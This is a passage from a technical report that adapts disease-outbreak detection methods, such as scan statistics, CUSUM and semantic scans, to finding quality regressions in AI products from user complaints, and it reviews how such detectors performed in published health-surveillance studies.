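4. Generate random data in which nothing has changed, repeat the whole search and record the highest score. Do this 999 times.
5. See where the real score ranks among the random ones.

The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If a candidate has c reports where e were expected, and there are N reports in all, then

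score = c × log(c/e) + (N − c) × log((N − c)/(N − e))

if c is greater than e, and zero otherwise. For the Korean complaints, the score is 40 × log(40/20) + 960 × log(960/980), or 27.7 − 19.8 = 7.9. The counts are thus about 2,800 times as likely if Korean users now complain at a different rate from everyone else as they are if nothing has changed. That figure exaggerates the evidence, because the search picked out the most extreme of many candidates. The random data in step 4 correct for this, since each random score is also the highest of many.

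The same score can therefore be more likely to arise by chance in one search than in another. In *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (2005), Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues ran daily searches on a year of New York emergency visits for diarrhea. In February 2002, 17 neighboring zip codes had 63 visits in two days, compared with an expected 34.7. Those counts give a score of about 9.3, which chance would equal or exceed about once in 5.5 years. In a separate search by hospital, one hospital had ten visits in a day, compared with an expected 2.3. The score was only about 7.0, but chance would produce one that high just once in 3.9 years. The hospital search had fewer opportunities to find a large excess by chance because it covered 38 hospitals rather than 183 zip codes.

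### What a recurrence interval means

Epidemiologists call these waiting times recurrence intervals. With one search a day, the recurrence interval in days is 1 divided by the p-value. If the real score ranks tenth among 1,000 (the 999 random scores and itself), its p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01, so chance alone would produce a score at least that high about once every 100 days.

According to *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan* (Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2024), New York's health department raises an alert when chance alone would produce a cluster at least as strong no more than once every 100 days on average. The department considers a cluster weak if this recurrence interval is under a year and very strong if it is 100 years or more. With daily searches, the usual scientific standard of p < 0.05 would cause a false alarm about every 20 days for each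 disease. A developer who ran a separate daily search for each of 100 complaint categories would get about one false alarm a day even at New York's threshold.

A weak alert can still be the first sign of a real problem. *Development and Evaluation of Statewide Prospective Spatiotemporal Legionellosis Cluster Surveillance* describes a cluster of Legionnaires' disease in New Jersey in 2019. The cluster's recurrence interval was 184 days when the system first detected it, and rose to 8,130 years as the number of cases grew from eight to 22.

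The intervals are only as reliable as the random data, which are usually generated as if reports arrived independently. Overdispersion makes high scores more common than they would be if that were true. When *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* applied Kulldorff's method to monthly counts of meningococcal disease in Germany, with a threshold that should have given one false alarm in 60 months, the method raised alerts during much of a two-year period. Some reflected a confirmed cluster around Aachen, but according to the review, the assumption about the counts was probably wrong. The review also cites work by the computer scientist Daniel Neill, who found that p-values from random data were misleading on three medical data sets.

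One alternative is to compare today's score with the scores from past days when nothing was wrong. This doesn't assume independence, but setting a 100-day threshold reliably would take several hundred such days, and few AI products stay unchanged for that long.

Statisticians also disagree about how a recurrence interval relates to the average run length. The relationship is hard to determine partly because searches on consecutive days share most of their data. A chance excess can therefore cause alerts for several days in a row, followed by a long gap, so the average wait for the next alert may be longer than the recurrence interval.

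### Where the expected counts come from

Kulldorff's original method requires the number of people at risk in each group. A developer could use the number of conversations, but an outside researcher who collects public posts has no such figure. Kulldorff and colleagues developed a version, the space-time permutation scan, that needs only the reports themselves:

expected count = group's reports over the whole period × all reports today / all reports over the whole period

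If 600 of the last 30,000 complaints were in Korean and 1,000 complaints arrived today, the expected number of Korean complaints today is 600 × 1,000 / 30,000 = 20.

To create the random data, the program shuffles which date goes with which language, so every day and every language keeps its real total. An outage that doubles everyone's complaints will therefore not cause an alert, and neither will a group that always complains a lot. The program can also shuffle dates only within the same day of the week, which would matter for an AI product with users in countries where the weekend falls on Friday and Saturday.

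Like the proportional reporting ratio, the method cannot detect a regression that affects all groups equally, and it can raise an alert about one group when complaints fall everywhere else. Levin-Rector and colleagues warn that a fall elsewhere is a plausible explanation for large clusters, though less so for small ones.

A developer therefore needs a detector on the total as well. In simulated New York outbreaks, Kulldorff, Zhang and colleagues found that a scan of the citywide total was much better than a spatial scan at detecting citywide outbreaks but performed poorly on local ones (*Benchmark Data and Power Calculations for Evaluating Disease Outbreak Detection Methods*). Adding the whole city to the spatial search helped only slightly, because the result still had to be corrected for testing all the circles.

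In its first year, New York's electronic system for emergency visits handled the two tasks separately. For the citywide scan, Heffernan and colleagues compared visit ratios over windows of one to three days, as described earlier. The spatial scan looked only at the most recent day and took its expected counts from each area's own history, because people in some neighborhoods always go to emergency rooms more often. The baseline was 14 days long and left out the day before the one under test. The expected count combined the area's visits that day with two comparisons:

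expected count = area's total visits today × city's syndrome share today × (area's past share / city's past share)

Suppose a hospital has 200 visits today. In the baseline period, 10% of its visits were respiratory, compared with 8% citywide. If the citywide share has risen to 12% today, the hospital's expected count is 200 × 0.12 × (0.10/0.08) = 30. A citywide flu season would raise the expected count at every hospital, so it would not look like a local cluster. The spatial scan produced about two alerts a month for each syndrome, none of which led to early detection of a local outbreak.

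Short baselines are risky in a scan because they contain random variation of their own. Kulldorff and colleagues tried using each zip code's count from a week earlier as its expected count. The search found at least one "statistically significant" cluster on every one of the 365 days. With so many areas, there was always one whose count had by chance been unusually low the week before.

### Groups of users instead of neighborhoods

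A scan can use groups other than places. Levin-Rector and colleagues used the serotype (strain) of *Salmonella* instead of location to find strains that were increasing faster than the disease as a whole. A developer could use any attribute it can attach to a report.

| Attribute | A regression that it could isolate | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Worse answers in Korean after new training | The text of the conversation |
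| Region | A fault in one data center | The account or the network address |
| App version | A bug in one release of a phone app | The app |
| Hardware platform | Stray characters from one type of chip | Server logs |
| Conversation length | Forgotten instructions in long sessions | Server logs |
| Type of use | Errors in tax advice but not in programming | A classifier, or a menu on the feedback form |

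Past regressions suggest that such a list will often be incomplete. The Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning affected only sessions idle for more than an hour. None of these six attributes would have isolated those sessions exactly, although conversation length might have come close.

The number of possible groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. With 20 languages, 30 regions, five app versions, three hardware platforms, four ranges of conversation length and ten types of use, there are 72 groups defined by one attribute and 1,867 defined by two. Allowing combinations of any size gives more than 850,000 groups, most of which would be empty on a day with 1,000 complaints.

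A wider search also needs stronger evidence. If we treat the groups as separate and similar in size, a search of the 72 single-attribute groups would produce a score as high as the Korean one by chance about once in 280 days. A search that included the pairs would produce one about every ten days, so the Korean complaints would not reach New York's 100-day threshold. But if the excess continued for a second day, the two-day window would contain 80 complaints instead of 40 and score 15.9, which would easily pass the threshold. The wider search would delay the alert by about one day here, but it could find a fault that affected only Korean speakers on one version of the app. Finer splits also tend to give staff more alerts to investigate.

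Conversation length has a natural order, so the program can scan neighboring ranges together, as it would neighboring zip codes. Two other kinds of scan suit languages and types of use, which have no such order.

### Tree-based scans

A tree-based scan works on categories arranged in a hierarchy. Drug-safety researchers use it because medical dictionaries are already organized this way. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* describes a tree that runs from single diagnoses, such as paralytic ileus (a bowel that stops moving), up to all diseases of the digestive system. The program calculates a score for every branch at every level, then compares the highest score with the highest scores from random data.

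Complaint categories can form a tree too. Suppose "forgets instructions", "repeats itself", "loses track of files" and "contradicts earlier answers" all belong to a larger category for memory problems. On a day with 1,000 complaints, each of the four gets 16 instead of the expected 10. Each scores about 1.5 alone, which is unremarkable. Together they have 64 complaints instead of 40 and score 6.4. A tree reduces the risk of defining categories too narrowly, because the scan tests both broad and narrow versions. App versions also fit into a tree, with 4.2.1 and 4.2.2 both under 4.2.

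Park, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection*, tested the tree-based scan against several other methods on simulated reports about 500 drugs and 300 kinds of side effect. Only the tree-based scan kept false positives at the intended rate. The simpler proportional reporting ratio produced too many false positives at its usual setting. No method was consistently best at finding the real effects.

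At least 44 studies on the method had been published by May 2025, according to *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Vaccine safety was the most common use. One of the studies found that small samples can cause inaccurate alerts when a category has no cases in the comparison data. A developer would have this problem with any complaint users had never made before.

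### Fast subset scans

A fast subset scan, which Neill introduced in 2012, can combine any groups. Thirty languages can form more than a billion sets, far too many to check one by one. The scan instead sorts the groups by the ratio of actual to expected reports, then checks only the top group, the top two, the top three and so on. Neill proved that, for many common scores, one of these sets always has the highest possible score.

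The table uses a simpler score, c × log(c/e) + e − c, which does not depend on the total number of reports.

| Language added | Actual / expected | Running total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 18 / 10 | 18 / 10 | 2.6 |
| Korean | 24 / 15 | 42 / 25 | 4.8 |
| Turkish | 28 / 20 | 70 / 45 | **5.9** |
| German | 52 / 50 | 122 / 95 | 3.5 |
| Spanish | 95 / 100 | 217 / 195 | 1.2 |

Checking five sets is enough to find the best of the 31 possible ones, which is Thai, Korean and Turkish. An engineer might then look for something the three languages have in common, such as a change in how the software divides their text into tokens.

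A search that is free to combine any groups will always find some set of languages with more complaints than usual, even in random data, and those languages may have nothing in common. The threshold for flagging a set therefore has to be higher. Levin-Rector and colleagues describe a similar problem on maps. Scans that allow any shape often find octopus-like clusters that join the worst areas with thin connections. Scans that use circles sometimes work better, even when the true outbreak has an irregular shape.

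In 2016 Zhe Zhang and Neill adapted subset scans to search for the groups of people for whom a machine-learning classifier's predictions were most inaccurate. They tried the method on a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will commit another crime, using records of what each defendant had gone on to do. A developer scanning complaints usually has no such record, and a cluster could appear just because one group has become more willing to complain.

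### Complaints that fit no existing category

All of these scans need categories, and a new kind of failure may not belong to any of them. A semantic scan creates new categories from the text. *Semantic Scan* (Maurya, Dyer and colleagues, 2016) starts with a topic model, a statistical method that finds sets of words that tend to occur together. The program learns 25 topics from old messages. It then learns 25 more from the last three days of messages while keeping the old topics fixed, so the new ones cover what the old ones do not. It assigns each message to its most likely topic and scans the new topics for clusters.

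To test this, the researchers took about 340,000 emergency visits in the Pittsburgh area. They removed every visit with a certain diagnosis, then put some of the complaints back to simulate an outbreak of a disease new to the program. They did this 100 times, using ten diagnoses. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm a month, the semantic scan detected 92% of the outbreaks, after an average of 5.0 days. Three other topic models, followed by the same kind of scan, detected 77% to 81% and took more than six days.

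The researchers ran a similar test on Yelp reviews from Las Vegas, which are closer to user feedback. They removed all reviews of one type of restaurant and reintroduced them in one part of the city, about 20 on the first day, 40 on the second and so on. The scan found 97% of these events in an average of 2.4 days. The events in both tests were concentrated in one area and grew quickly, which is the easiest case for this method. A regression that produced a few oddly worded complaints a day would take longer to find.

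Nobles, Lall and colleagues (2022) tested a later version of the semantic scan more realistically in *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats*. They applied it to 28 million emergency visits in New York and added age and sex to the groups it searched. City epidemiologists then reviewed its 500 strongest clusters and 500 from a program that looked for unusual keywords, without knowing which program had found each cluster. They judged 320 of the semantic scan's clusters meaningful, compared with 246 of the keyword program's. One cluster the scan found was a group of nine people who had drunk tainted coffee, an event for which no health department would have prepared a category.

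Some clusters counted as meaningful, such as car accidents, were not useful. The researchers therefore let the epidemiologists mark topics to ignore or monitor. On about nine months of past data, the version with this feedback found 49 highly relevant clusters, compared with 32 for a version without it. It repeated three clusters of a kind that the staff had asked to ignore, while the other version repeated 78. The epidemiologists reviewed five clusters per day of data from each version, or roughly 1,300 per version. Even with feedback, only about one in 27 of these was highly relevant.

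The method is weaker when a new problem produces familiar complaints. Nobles and colleagues applied it to New York City's emergency visits from the spring of 2020. At least 30 of the 33 strongest clusters were related to COVID-19, but the earliest dated from March 17, more than two weeks after the city's first confirmed case. Most patients reported a cough or a fever, and the program initially counted many of them as ordinary respiratory cases. A regression that made a chatbot slightly less careful would be harder to detect for the same reason, because people already complain about carelessness every day.

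Differences in wording can also split a cluster. If hospitals use different terms for the same illness, the program may put the cases in separate topics, each too small to cause an alert. This problem would be much worse for an AI product with users in many languages. A language model that groups messages by meaning should reduce it, but the developer would have to recheck the false alarm rate, because the published results are for topic models.

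### When nobody recorded the attribute

A scan can find an affected group only if the reports contain something that identifies it. The Claude routing bug of 2025 affected people whose requests had gone to the wrong servers, but who could otherwise have been almost anyone. If complaints do not record the server, the extra complaints it caused are spread across larger groups.

The table uses the earlier example of a day with 1,000 complaints, when the affected users sent 20 more than expected. It shows the score when the scan can test only a larger group that contains those users.

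| Group the scan can test | Expected | Actual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the affected users | 20 | 40 | 7.9 |
| A group five times as large | 100 | 120 | 2.1 |
| A group ten times as large | 200 | 220 | 1.2 |
| Half of all users | 500 | 520 | 0.8 |

A search of about 2,000 groups would often produce a score of 5 by chance, so the excess is detectable only in the first row. To reach the original score in the group of 100, the fault would need to cause about 40 extra complaints instead of 20. These cases are also favorable because all the affected users belong to the larger group. If the affected users were spread evenly over every language, region and app version, the scan would find nothing.

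Health departments can miss outbreaks in the same way. Kulldorff and colleagues point out that people who fall ill after an exposure at work or on the subway may live all over the city, so a search by home address may not find the outbreak. They searched both by home zip code and by hospital, and none of the strongest clusters in one search matched any in the other. Levin-Rector and colleagues recommend collecting work addresses as well as home addresses when an outbreak may have started far from where people live.

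Developers can collect most of this information automatically, but only during the conversation. If the software does not save which server, chip and settings produced an answer, nobody can add them to the complaint a week later. OpenAI's Codex team changed its feedback command for this reason. Public posts rarely include such details. An outside researcher could probably use these posts to find a regression in Korean, but not one confined to a single type of chip.

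## How the detectors performed on simulated outbreaks

Sensitivity is hard to measure on real outbreaks, so researchers often add artificial outbreaks to a series of counts and check how many the detector finds. Their results suggest that a detector with few false alarms will catch most large, sudden rises but miss most small or gradual ones.

### How researchers run the tests

Jackson, Baer and colleagues, in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, tested six detectors on real visits to nine emergency departments in the Seattle area. Their test had five steps:

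1. They chose four syndromes, which averaged from 2 to 60 visits a day. They used the counts from 2001 to 2003 as history and those from 2004 for the test.
2. They designed 310 artificial outbreaks. Each added 5 to 50 visits over a period of 1 to 32 days, and those longer than a day followed the shape of one of five historical outbreaks.
3. They ran each detector on the real counts alone and set its threshold so that it raised an alert on 1% of days.
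4. They added an outbreak, ran the detector again, and recorded whether it raised an alert during the outbreak and on which day.
5. They moved the outbreak to another start date and repeated the test, for 183 dates in all.

The third step makes the comparison fair, because any detector catches more outbreaks if its threshold is lower. The researchers called the 1% an alert rate rather than a false alarm rate because some of those alerts may have been correct. The real counts included flu seasons and probably some unknown outbreaks.

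An AI developer could test its own detectors in the same way, by adding artificial complaints to past counts.

### Small and gradual outbreaks

The best of the six detectors was a regression model that adjusted for the day of the week, the month, holidays and a long-term trend. It detected 54% of the outbreaks, compared with 34% to 39% for C1, C2 and C3. Results varied widely around these averages. The table gives the regression model's results for flu-like illness, which averaged 35 visits a day. The ranges cover the five outbreak shapes. The last row is a calculation of how often random alerts would fall within an outbreak.

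| Extra visits in total | All on one day | Over 8 days | Over 32 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 6–10% | 17–33% |
| 20 | 46% | 13–21% | 26–35% |
| 35 | 84% | 32–53% | 30–39% |
| 50 | 98% | 47–75% | 33–44% |
| Random alerts on 1% of days | 1% | 8% | 28% |

The model usually detected an outbreak that doubled the count for one day. When the same 35 extra visits were spread over eight days, it missed about half or more of the outbreaks. The results for 32-day outbreaks look better than they are, because a long outbreak gives a detector more chances to raise an alert by accident. Jackson and colleagues point out that large, sudden rises are also the ones a doctor, or anyone looking at a graph, would be most likely to notice without a detector.

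Outbreaks were also easier to detect in a syndrome that normally had few visits, because the same number of extra visits stands out more against a small count. The regression model found 85% of outbreaks in the syndrome that averaged 2 visits a day and 28% in the one that averaged 60.

*Initial Evaluation of the Early Aberration Reporting System*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, compared a sudden outbreak with a slow one, using simulated data based on respiratory infections at a hospital in Florida. The share of patients with an infection tripled immediately in the sudden outbreak and by the fourth day in the slow one. With false alarms on about 2% of days, a Shewhart chart had about a 60% chance of an alert on the first day of the sudden outbreak and less than a 5% chance on the first day of the slow one. An update that reaches all users at once would be more like the sudden outbreak, and a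 staged rollout more like the slow one.

New York's health department got worse results when it tested mostly small outbreaks. Mathes, Lall and colleagues added 300 artificial citywide outbreaks to two years of the city's real counts (*Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, 2017). They set each detector to raise an alert on about 5% of days without an artificial outbreak. Holt-Winters, a forecasting method that gives more weight to recent counts, found the most outbreaks, at 19%. A scan of the citywide total found 11%. They also tested the detectors on 120 local outbreaks, which typically added about two visits a day in a zip code that normally had four. The spatial scan found 3% of these, and the space-time permutation scan found none.

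The ranking of the citywide detectors is more trustworthy than the percentages. Mathes and colleagues report that Holt-Winters found 19% of outbreaks overall, but at least 27% in every group when they break down the results by size and shape. These figures are inconsistent, and they do not explain the difference. Some of the higher percentages are also unimpressive. Holt-Winters found 45% to 65% of the outbreaks that lasted 15 to 32 days, but independent random alerts on 5% of days would coincide with 54% to 81% of them.

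### Comparisons with unequal false alarm rates

Some tests ran each detector at its standard settings, which makes the results easy to misread. Hutwagner and colleagues generated 56,000 artificial series, each with six years of daily counts, and added outbreaks to most of them. C1 detected 60% of the outbreaks, C2 71% and C3 82%. Of two other detectors that need five years of data, one detected only 44%, and the other, a seasonally adjusted CUSUM, detected about as many as C3. The researchers concluded that detectors could work well without years of past data.

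However, C3 raised alerts on 4.6% of days without an outbreak, compared with 3% to 4% for C1 and C2. The seasonally adjusted CUSUM raised them on 11.3% of such days, or about 41 days a year for each series. C3's lead over C2 disappeared in studies that compared them at the same false alarm rate. In Seattle, C3 found 36% of outbreaks and C2 found 39%. Zhu and colleagues found that C3 needed a threshold of about 4.75, instead of its usual 2, to have as few false alarms as C2, and concluded that C3 was not more sensitive than C2.

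The same problem is much larger in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017). They tested 21 detectors on 231,000 simulated series of weekly counts, mostly using the default settings of a popular software package. The table gives three of the results.

| Detector | Weeks with a false alarm | Outbreaks detected | Detected in the first week | Alert weeks that were real |
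|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Farrington method | 1.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% | 58.3% |
| C2 | 8.5% | 68.0% | 57.1% | 25.1% |
| CUSUM with a regression baseline | 44.2% | 84.4% | 73.8% | 9.9% |

CUSUM found the most outbreaks, but it raised false alarms in almost half of all weeks. The outbreaks lasted about three weeks on average, and independent random alerts at that rate would coincide with about 83% of three-week outbreaks. The first-week detection figures are better evidence that CUSUM was responding to the outbreaks, because random alerts would catch only 44% of outbreaks in their first week. A higher threshold would have prevented many of the false alarms, so the result is not a fair test of CUSUM. Bédubourg and Le Strat concluded that none of the 21 detectors performed well enough for reliable monitoring in a large surveillance system.

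### The value of a good baseline

A better baseline can improve detection without adding false alarms. To compare baselines, Zhou and colleagues added 3,714 artificial outbreaks to their counts from US veterans' facilities. The outbreaks lasted three to ten days and were designed to add about two standard deviations to the count on the peak day. Every detector had a 56-day baseline and raised alerts on 1% of days. The next table gives the share of outbreaks each detector found at the busier facilities, first with a single baseline for all days and then with one baseline for weekdays and another for weekends and holidays.

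| Detector | Single baseline | Separate baselines |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | 27.8% | 57.0% |
| CUSUM | 27.9% | 55.1% |
| C2, adjusted for total visits | 47.2% | 58.7% |
| Regression model | 48.5% | 65.7% |

Separating the days doubled the number of outbreaks that C2 detected and shortened its average delay from 3.3 days to 2.8. Replacing C2 with CUSUM made almost no difference, but the researchers counted only alerts that came by the peak of the outbreak, which fell on average between the second and third day, so CUSUM had little time to add up small excesses.

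CUSUM had more time to detect outbreaks in the simulations by Fricker and colleagues, where they lasted up to 15 days. In one kind of series, averaging 90 cases a day over the year, they tested medium-sized outbreaks that peaked at about 22 extra cases. CUSUM with a 56-day baseline detected nearly 80% of the longest ones, while C1 and C2 detected only about 25% to 35% of the outbreaks. With a seven-day baseline, CUSUM did no better than C1 and C2. The longer baseline explains only part of CUSUM's success, because a simple threshold with the same 56-day baseline missed many more outbreaks than CUSUM did.

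In the New York study, however, CUSUM detected fewer than 2% of the outbreaks, even though it also used a 56-day baseline. One possible reason is that the New York baseline allowed for a curved trend, which can adjust to a lasting rise even faster than a straight line can. That would not explain why CUSUM also missed 90% of the large one-day spikes, although it is generally weaker on those. Developers considering CUSUM should test it on their own data first.

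Most baselines also assume that one day's random variation has no effect on the next, but busy days often follow other busy days, which statisticians call serial correlation. Zhu and colleagues ran their simulations with and without it. Even a moderate correlation of about 0.28 between one day and the next reduced the Shewhart chart's chance of detection from about 20% to 7.5% when false alarms occurred on 4% of days, though it hardly affected C2. Complaints about AI models are probably serially correlated too.

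### The price of earlier alerts

Noufaily and colleagues compared two regression-based detectors that England's health agency has used. They simulated 16 kinds of daily series and added outbreaks that lasted about three weeks. RAMMIE, which the agency developed for daily counts, typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than the improved Farrington method, and it detected more of them, especially small ones. But it also raised alerts on 4.7% of days without an outbreak, compared with 1.9% for Farrington. If those rates applied to all 12,000 of the agency's daily series, RAMMIE would produce about 560 false alerts a day and Farrington about 230.

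RAMMIE was faster partly because it allowed more false alarms. It also used each day's count, whereas the researchers ran the Farrington method on seven-day totals, which dilute the first days of a rise. They also counted each missed outbreak as a delay lasting the whole outbreak, which made the Farrington method look slower because it missed more outbreaks.

Leaving out missed outbreaks creates the opposite problem. Fricker and colleagues measured delay only for the outbreaks each detector found. In one kind of series with low counts, C1 had the shortest average delay but missed 85% to 90% of the outbreaks, quickly finding only the most obvious ones. A developer told that a detector takes two days on average therefore also needs to know how many regressions it never detects.

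Detectors that raise more false alarms do not always detect outbreaks much sooner. In Bédubourg and Le Strat's simulations, the improved Farrington method took an average of 1.23 weeks to detect an outbreak, and a version of CUSUM with false alarms in 40% of weeks took 1.16 weeks, about half a day less. The main benefit of the extra alarms was that CUSUM found nearly twice as many outbreaks, though some of those detections were probably accidental.

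### Machine-learning detectors

Machine learning has produced some good results, but the evidence that it beats simpler methods is weak. Díaz-Cao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the application of sequence data to the identification of outbreaks*, tested 24 detectors on data from a large pig producer in the United States. For each week, they counted the farms where a new strain of a common pig virus appeared, then added artificial outbreaks of five sizes. They trained one of the detectors, an LSTM (a neural network that learns patterns in a sequence), on about three years of counts.

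Detectors based on the LSTM were among the best overall, along with some simpler statistical methods. However, the researchers did not set all the detectors to the same alert rate. Depending on the detector, alerts occurred in 1% to 16% of weeks outside the artificial outbreaks, and several of the detectors that found the most outbreaks also had high alert rates. Outbreak size made a much clearer difference than the choice of detector. The median detector found 10% of the smallest outbreaks and 94.5% of the largest.

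The choice of data also mattered. Díaz-Cao and colleagues ran five of the detectors on less specific counts, scaling the outbreaks to the variation in each series. On average, the five found 68.6% of medium-sized outbreaks in counts of new strains, but only 6.2% in counts of all requests for laboratory tests. A developer might likewise learn more from a well-defined complaint category than from the total number of support tickets.

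The LSTM learned to predict normal counts, so it did not need examples of past outbreaks. A supervised model needs them because it learns from days already labeled as normal or as part of an outbreak. *Ensemble-labeling of infectious disease time series to evaluate early warning systems* compares a supervised model with C1, chosen partly because it needs no labels. Few AI developers have enough confirmed regressions to train a supervised model without also creating artificial ones.

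### Why the figures are hard to compare

Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues noted in *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* (2006) that researchers had no standard way to evaluate outbreak detectors. The later studies still use different definitions. The table gives the range across the detectors in each study, except where it names particular detectors.

| Study | Counts | False alarms or background alerts | Outbreaks detected | Delay |
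|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutwagner and colleagues | Simulated, daily | 3–11% of days | 44–83% | Similar for C1, C2 and C3 |
| Zhu and colleagues, slow outbreak | Simulated, daily | About 5% | 32–97% within four days | 2.6 days for the Shewhart chart, if detected within four days |
| Jackson and colleagues | Real, daily | 1% of days | 34–54% | Often one or two days when normal counts were low |
| Fricker and colleagues, medium outbreaks | Simulated, daily | One per 100 days on average | C1 and C2: about 25–35%; CUSUM: up to nearly 80% | About 4–7 days for 15-day outbreaks |
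| Zhou and colleagues | Real, daily | 1% of days | 26–66% by the peak | 2.6–3.3 days |
| Bédubourg and Le Strat | Simulated, weekly | 0.7–60% of weeks | 43–84% | About 1.2 weeks for two detectors |
| Mathes and colleagues, citywide | Real, daily | 5% of days | Under 2% to 19% | Measured as a share of the outbreak |
| Noufaily and colleagues | Simulated, daily | 2–19% of days | Most large outbreaks, fewer small ones | RAMMIE 2–3 days earlier than Farrington |
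| Díaz-Cao and colleagues | Real, weekly | 1–16% of weeks | Median of 10% for the smallest, 94.5% for the largest | Share detected in the first week |

Even when studies report delays in days, they measure them differently. Suppose an outbreak starts on Monday and peaks on Wednesday, and a detector raises an alert on Tuesday. Hutwagner and colleagues would record a delay of one day, and Zhou and colleagues would record two. If the detector never raised an alert, Hutwagner and colleagues would leave the outbreak out of the average, and Zhou and colleagues would record a delay of four days.

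Some of the figures for predictive value are also misleading. Noufaily and colleagues report that 99.7% of the Farrington method's detections were correct, but at its false alarm rate, the method would produce about six days of false alerts for every simulated outbreak. They say that predictive value is not very informative in their study because every series contained exactly one outbreak.

The studies also disagree about one-day spikes, which Hutwagner and colleagues found the hardest outbreaks to detect and Jackson and colleagues found the easiest. In Jackson and colleagues' Seattle simulations, every outbreak of a given size had the same total number of visits, so shorter outbreaks added more visits per day. If a short outbreak adds no more visits per day than a long one, the detector has fewer days on which to detect it.

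### How realistic the tests are

Simulated counts probably make detectors look better than they are. The counts follow regular seasonal and weekly patterns, without the missing files, coding changes and unusual weeks found in real data. C1, C2 and C3 found 60% to 82% of outbreaks in Hutwagner and colleagues' simulated series but only 34% to 39% in the real Seattle data. The simulated test also allowed more false alarms and used different outbreaks, so the type of data may explain only part of this gap.

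Tests on real counts can also be too optimistic. Zhou and colleagues set each detector's threshold using the same period in which they tested it. A health department has to choose its threshold in advance, so its alert rate may turn out higher or lower than intended. An artificial outbreak also appears in the correct category on the correct day, whereas real complaints can arrive late or end up in the wrong category.

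In other ways the tests are too harsh. When a detector finds a real outbreak that was already in the data, researchers usually have to count the alert as false, as Mathes and colleagues acknowledge. Most tests also use only one series at a time, although a real outbreak may show up in several.

Overall detection rates depend heavily on which outbreaks the researchers simulate. If Jackson and colleagues had left out the smallest outbreaks, their best detector would have scored well above 54% without any change to its method. Detection rates for outbreaks of a particular size and duration are therefore more useful than the average.

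*Detecting early signals of COVID-19 outbreaks in 2020 in small areas* tested two detectors against real, confirmed outbreaks in two Italian provinces, 966 in the first half of the year and 426 in the second. In one province, the detectors performed about equally well in the first half, but one did better in the second. Testing on a single period may therefore not be enough to choose between detectors.

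Evaluations of real systems can also give much higher figures. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* combined studies of networks that gather early information about outbreaks and estimated that these networks detected 91% of outbreaks. The results varied widely, and the figure for Ebola was about 30%. These networks do more than apply a threshold to daily counts, and evaluations of them, unlike simulations, cannot include outbreaks that nobody discovered.

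The most important difference for AI monitoring is that the simulated outbreaks all ended on their own, usually within a few weeks. A regression in an AI model can last much longer, so that the complaints it causes become part of the baseline the detector uses for comparison. Fricker and colleagues saw this effect in their largest outbreaks, where C1 missed more of the long ones than of the short ones. A developer who tests a detector on past complaints should therefore include artificial rises that never end.

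## What health departments learned from investigating alerts

To find out whether an alert is real, a health department has to read patient lists, call hospitals and sometimes collect stool samples. Researchers running a simulation already know, because they added the outbreaks themselves. New York City investigated its alerts for years and published the results. Its system showed when flu and stomach viruses were spreading through the whole city, but it found no confirmed local outbreaks.

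### New York's record

In *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, Balter, Weiss and colleagues reviewed all 236 alerts for diarrhea or vomiting from November 2001 to August 2004. Of these, 98 were citywide and 138 were spatial (by hospital or zip code).

Staff could not link any of the 138 spatial alerts to an outbreak. Of the citywide alerts, 73 came during the yearly waves of norovirus and rotavirus, two common causes of stomach illness. Staff believed a rise in diarrhea after the August 2003 blackout was real, but they never identified the cause. They linked no other citywide alerts to outbreaks.

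Over the same period, the department investigated 49 outbreaks of stomach illness, each involving more than ten people, that it had learned about in other ways. The system detected none of them. If those outbreaks were typical, the system would probably detect fewer than 6% of such outbreaks, since one that detected more would have less than a 5% chance of missing all 49.

It is less certain that all 138 spatial alerts were false. Most patients had gone home by the time an alert came, emergency doctors rarely order laboratory tests for an upset stomach, and staff kept written records of only 20 of the 236 investigations. Burkom and colleagues prefer the term "background alarm" to "false alarm" because it is so hard to prove that nothing was wrong.

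Alerts for fever and respiratory illness were also more frequent than chance explains. Two syndromes tested every day for a year at a 1% threshold should produce about seven chance alerts. In the system's first year, Heffernan and colleagues got 25 from the search by hospital and 18 from the search by zip code. The extra alerts may have come from small, real clusters that nobody could confirm, or from daily counts that varied more than the statistical model assumed.

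The system did much better with influenza. On December 25, 2001, it raised a citywide alert for respiratory illness, and more alerts for respiratory illness and fever followed over the next six days. The alerts came two weeks before laboratories found more flu in their samples and three weeks before a network of reporting doctors noticed a rise. When staff later arranged the laboratory results by the date patients had fallen ill, the increase coincided with the alerts, so the system was early because its data arrived sooner, not because emergency patients fell ill first.

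Flu was a favorable case because it affects thousands of people and the department expects it every winter. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be a fault that affects most users.

### Why the system missed known outbreaks

In 36 of the 49 outbreaks, few or no patients went to an emergency room. In two more, many patients were visitors who had left the city before their symptoms began. A lower threshold would not have helped detect these 38 outbreaks, because the data contained almost no trace of them.

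In the other 11, patients did go to emergency rooms in the city. Balter and colleagues explain ten of these:

- In three outbreaks, the patients went to hospitals that did not send data.
- In three, they arrived over several days or weeks.
- In two, the hospital registered them as a group, under a label such as "school incident" that the program could not assign to a syndrome.
- In two, several of these problems occurred together.

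In *Field Investigations of Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance Signals*, Steiner-Sichel, Greenko and colleagues describe an outbreak at a nursing home in December 2002, when 80 of 320 residents fell ill. The home said 15 of them had gone to one hospital on December 1. That hospital sent data to the city, so city staff wanted to know why there had been no alert.

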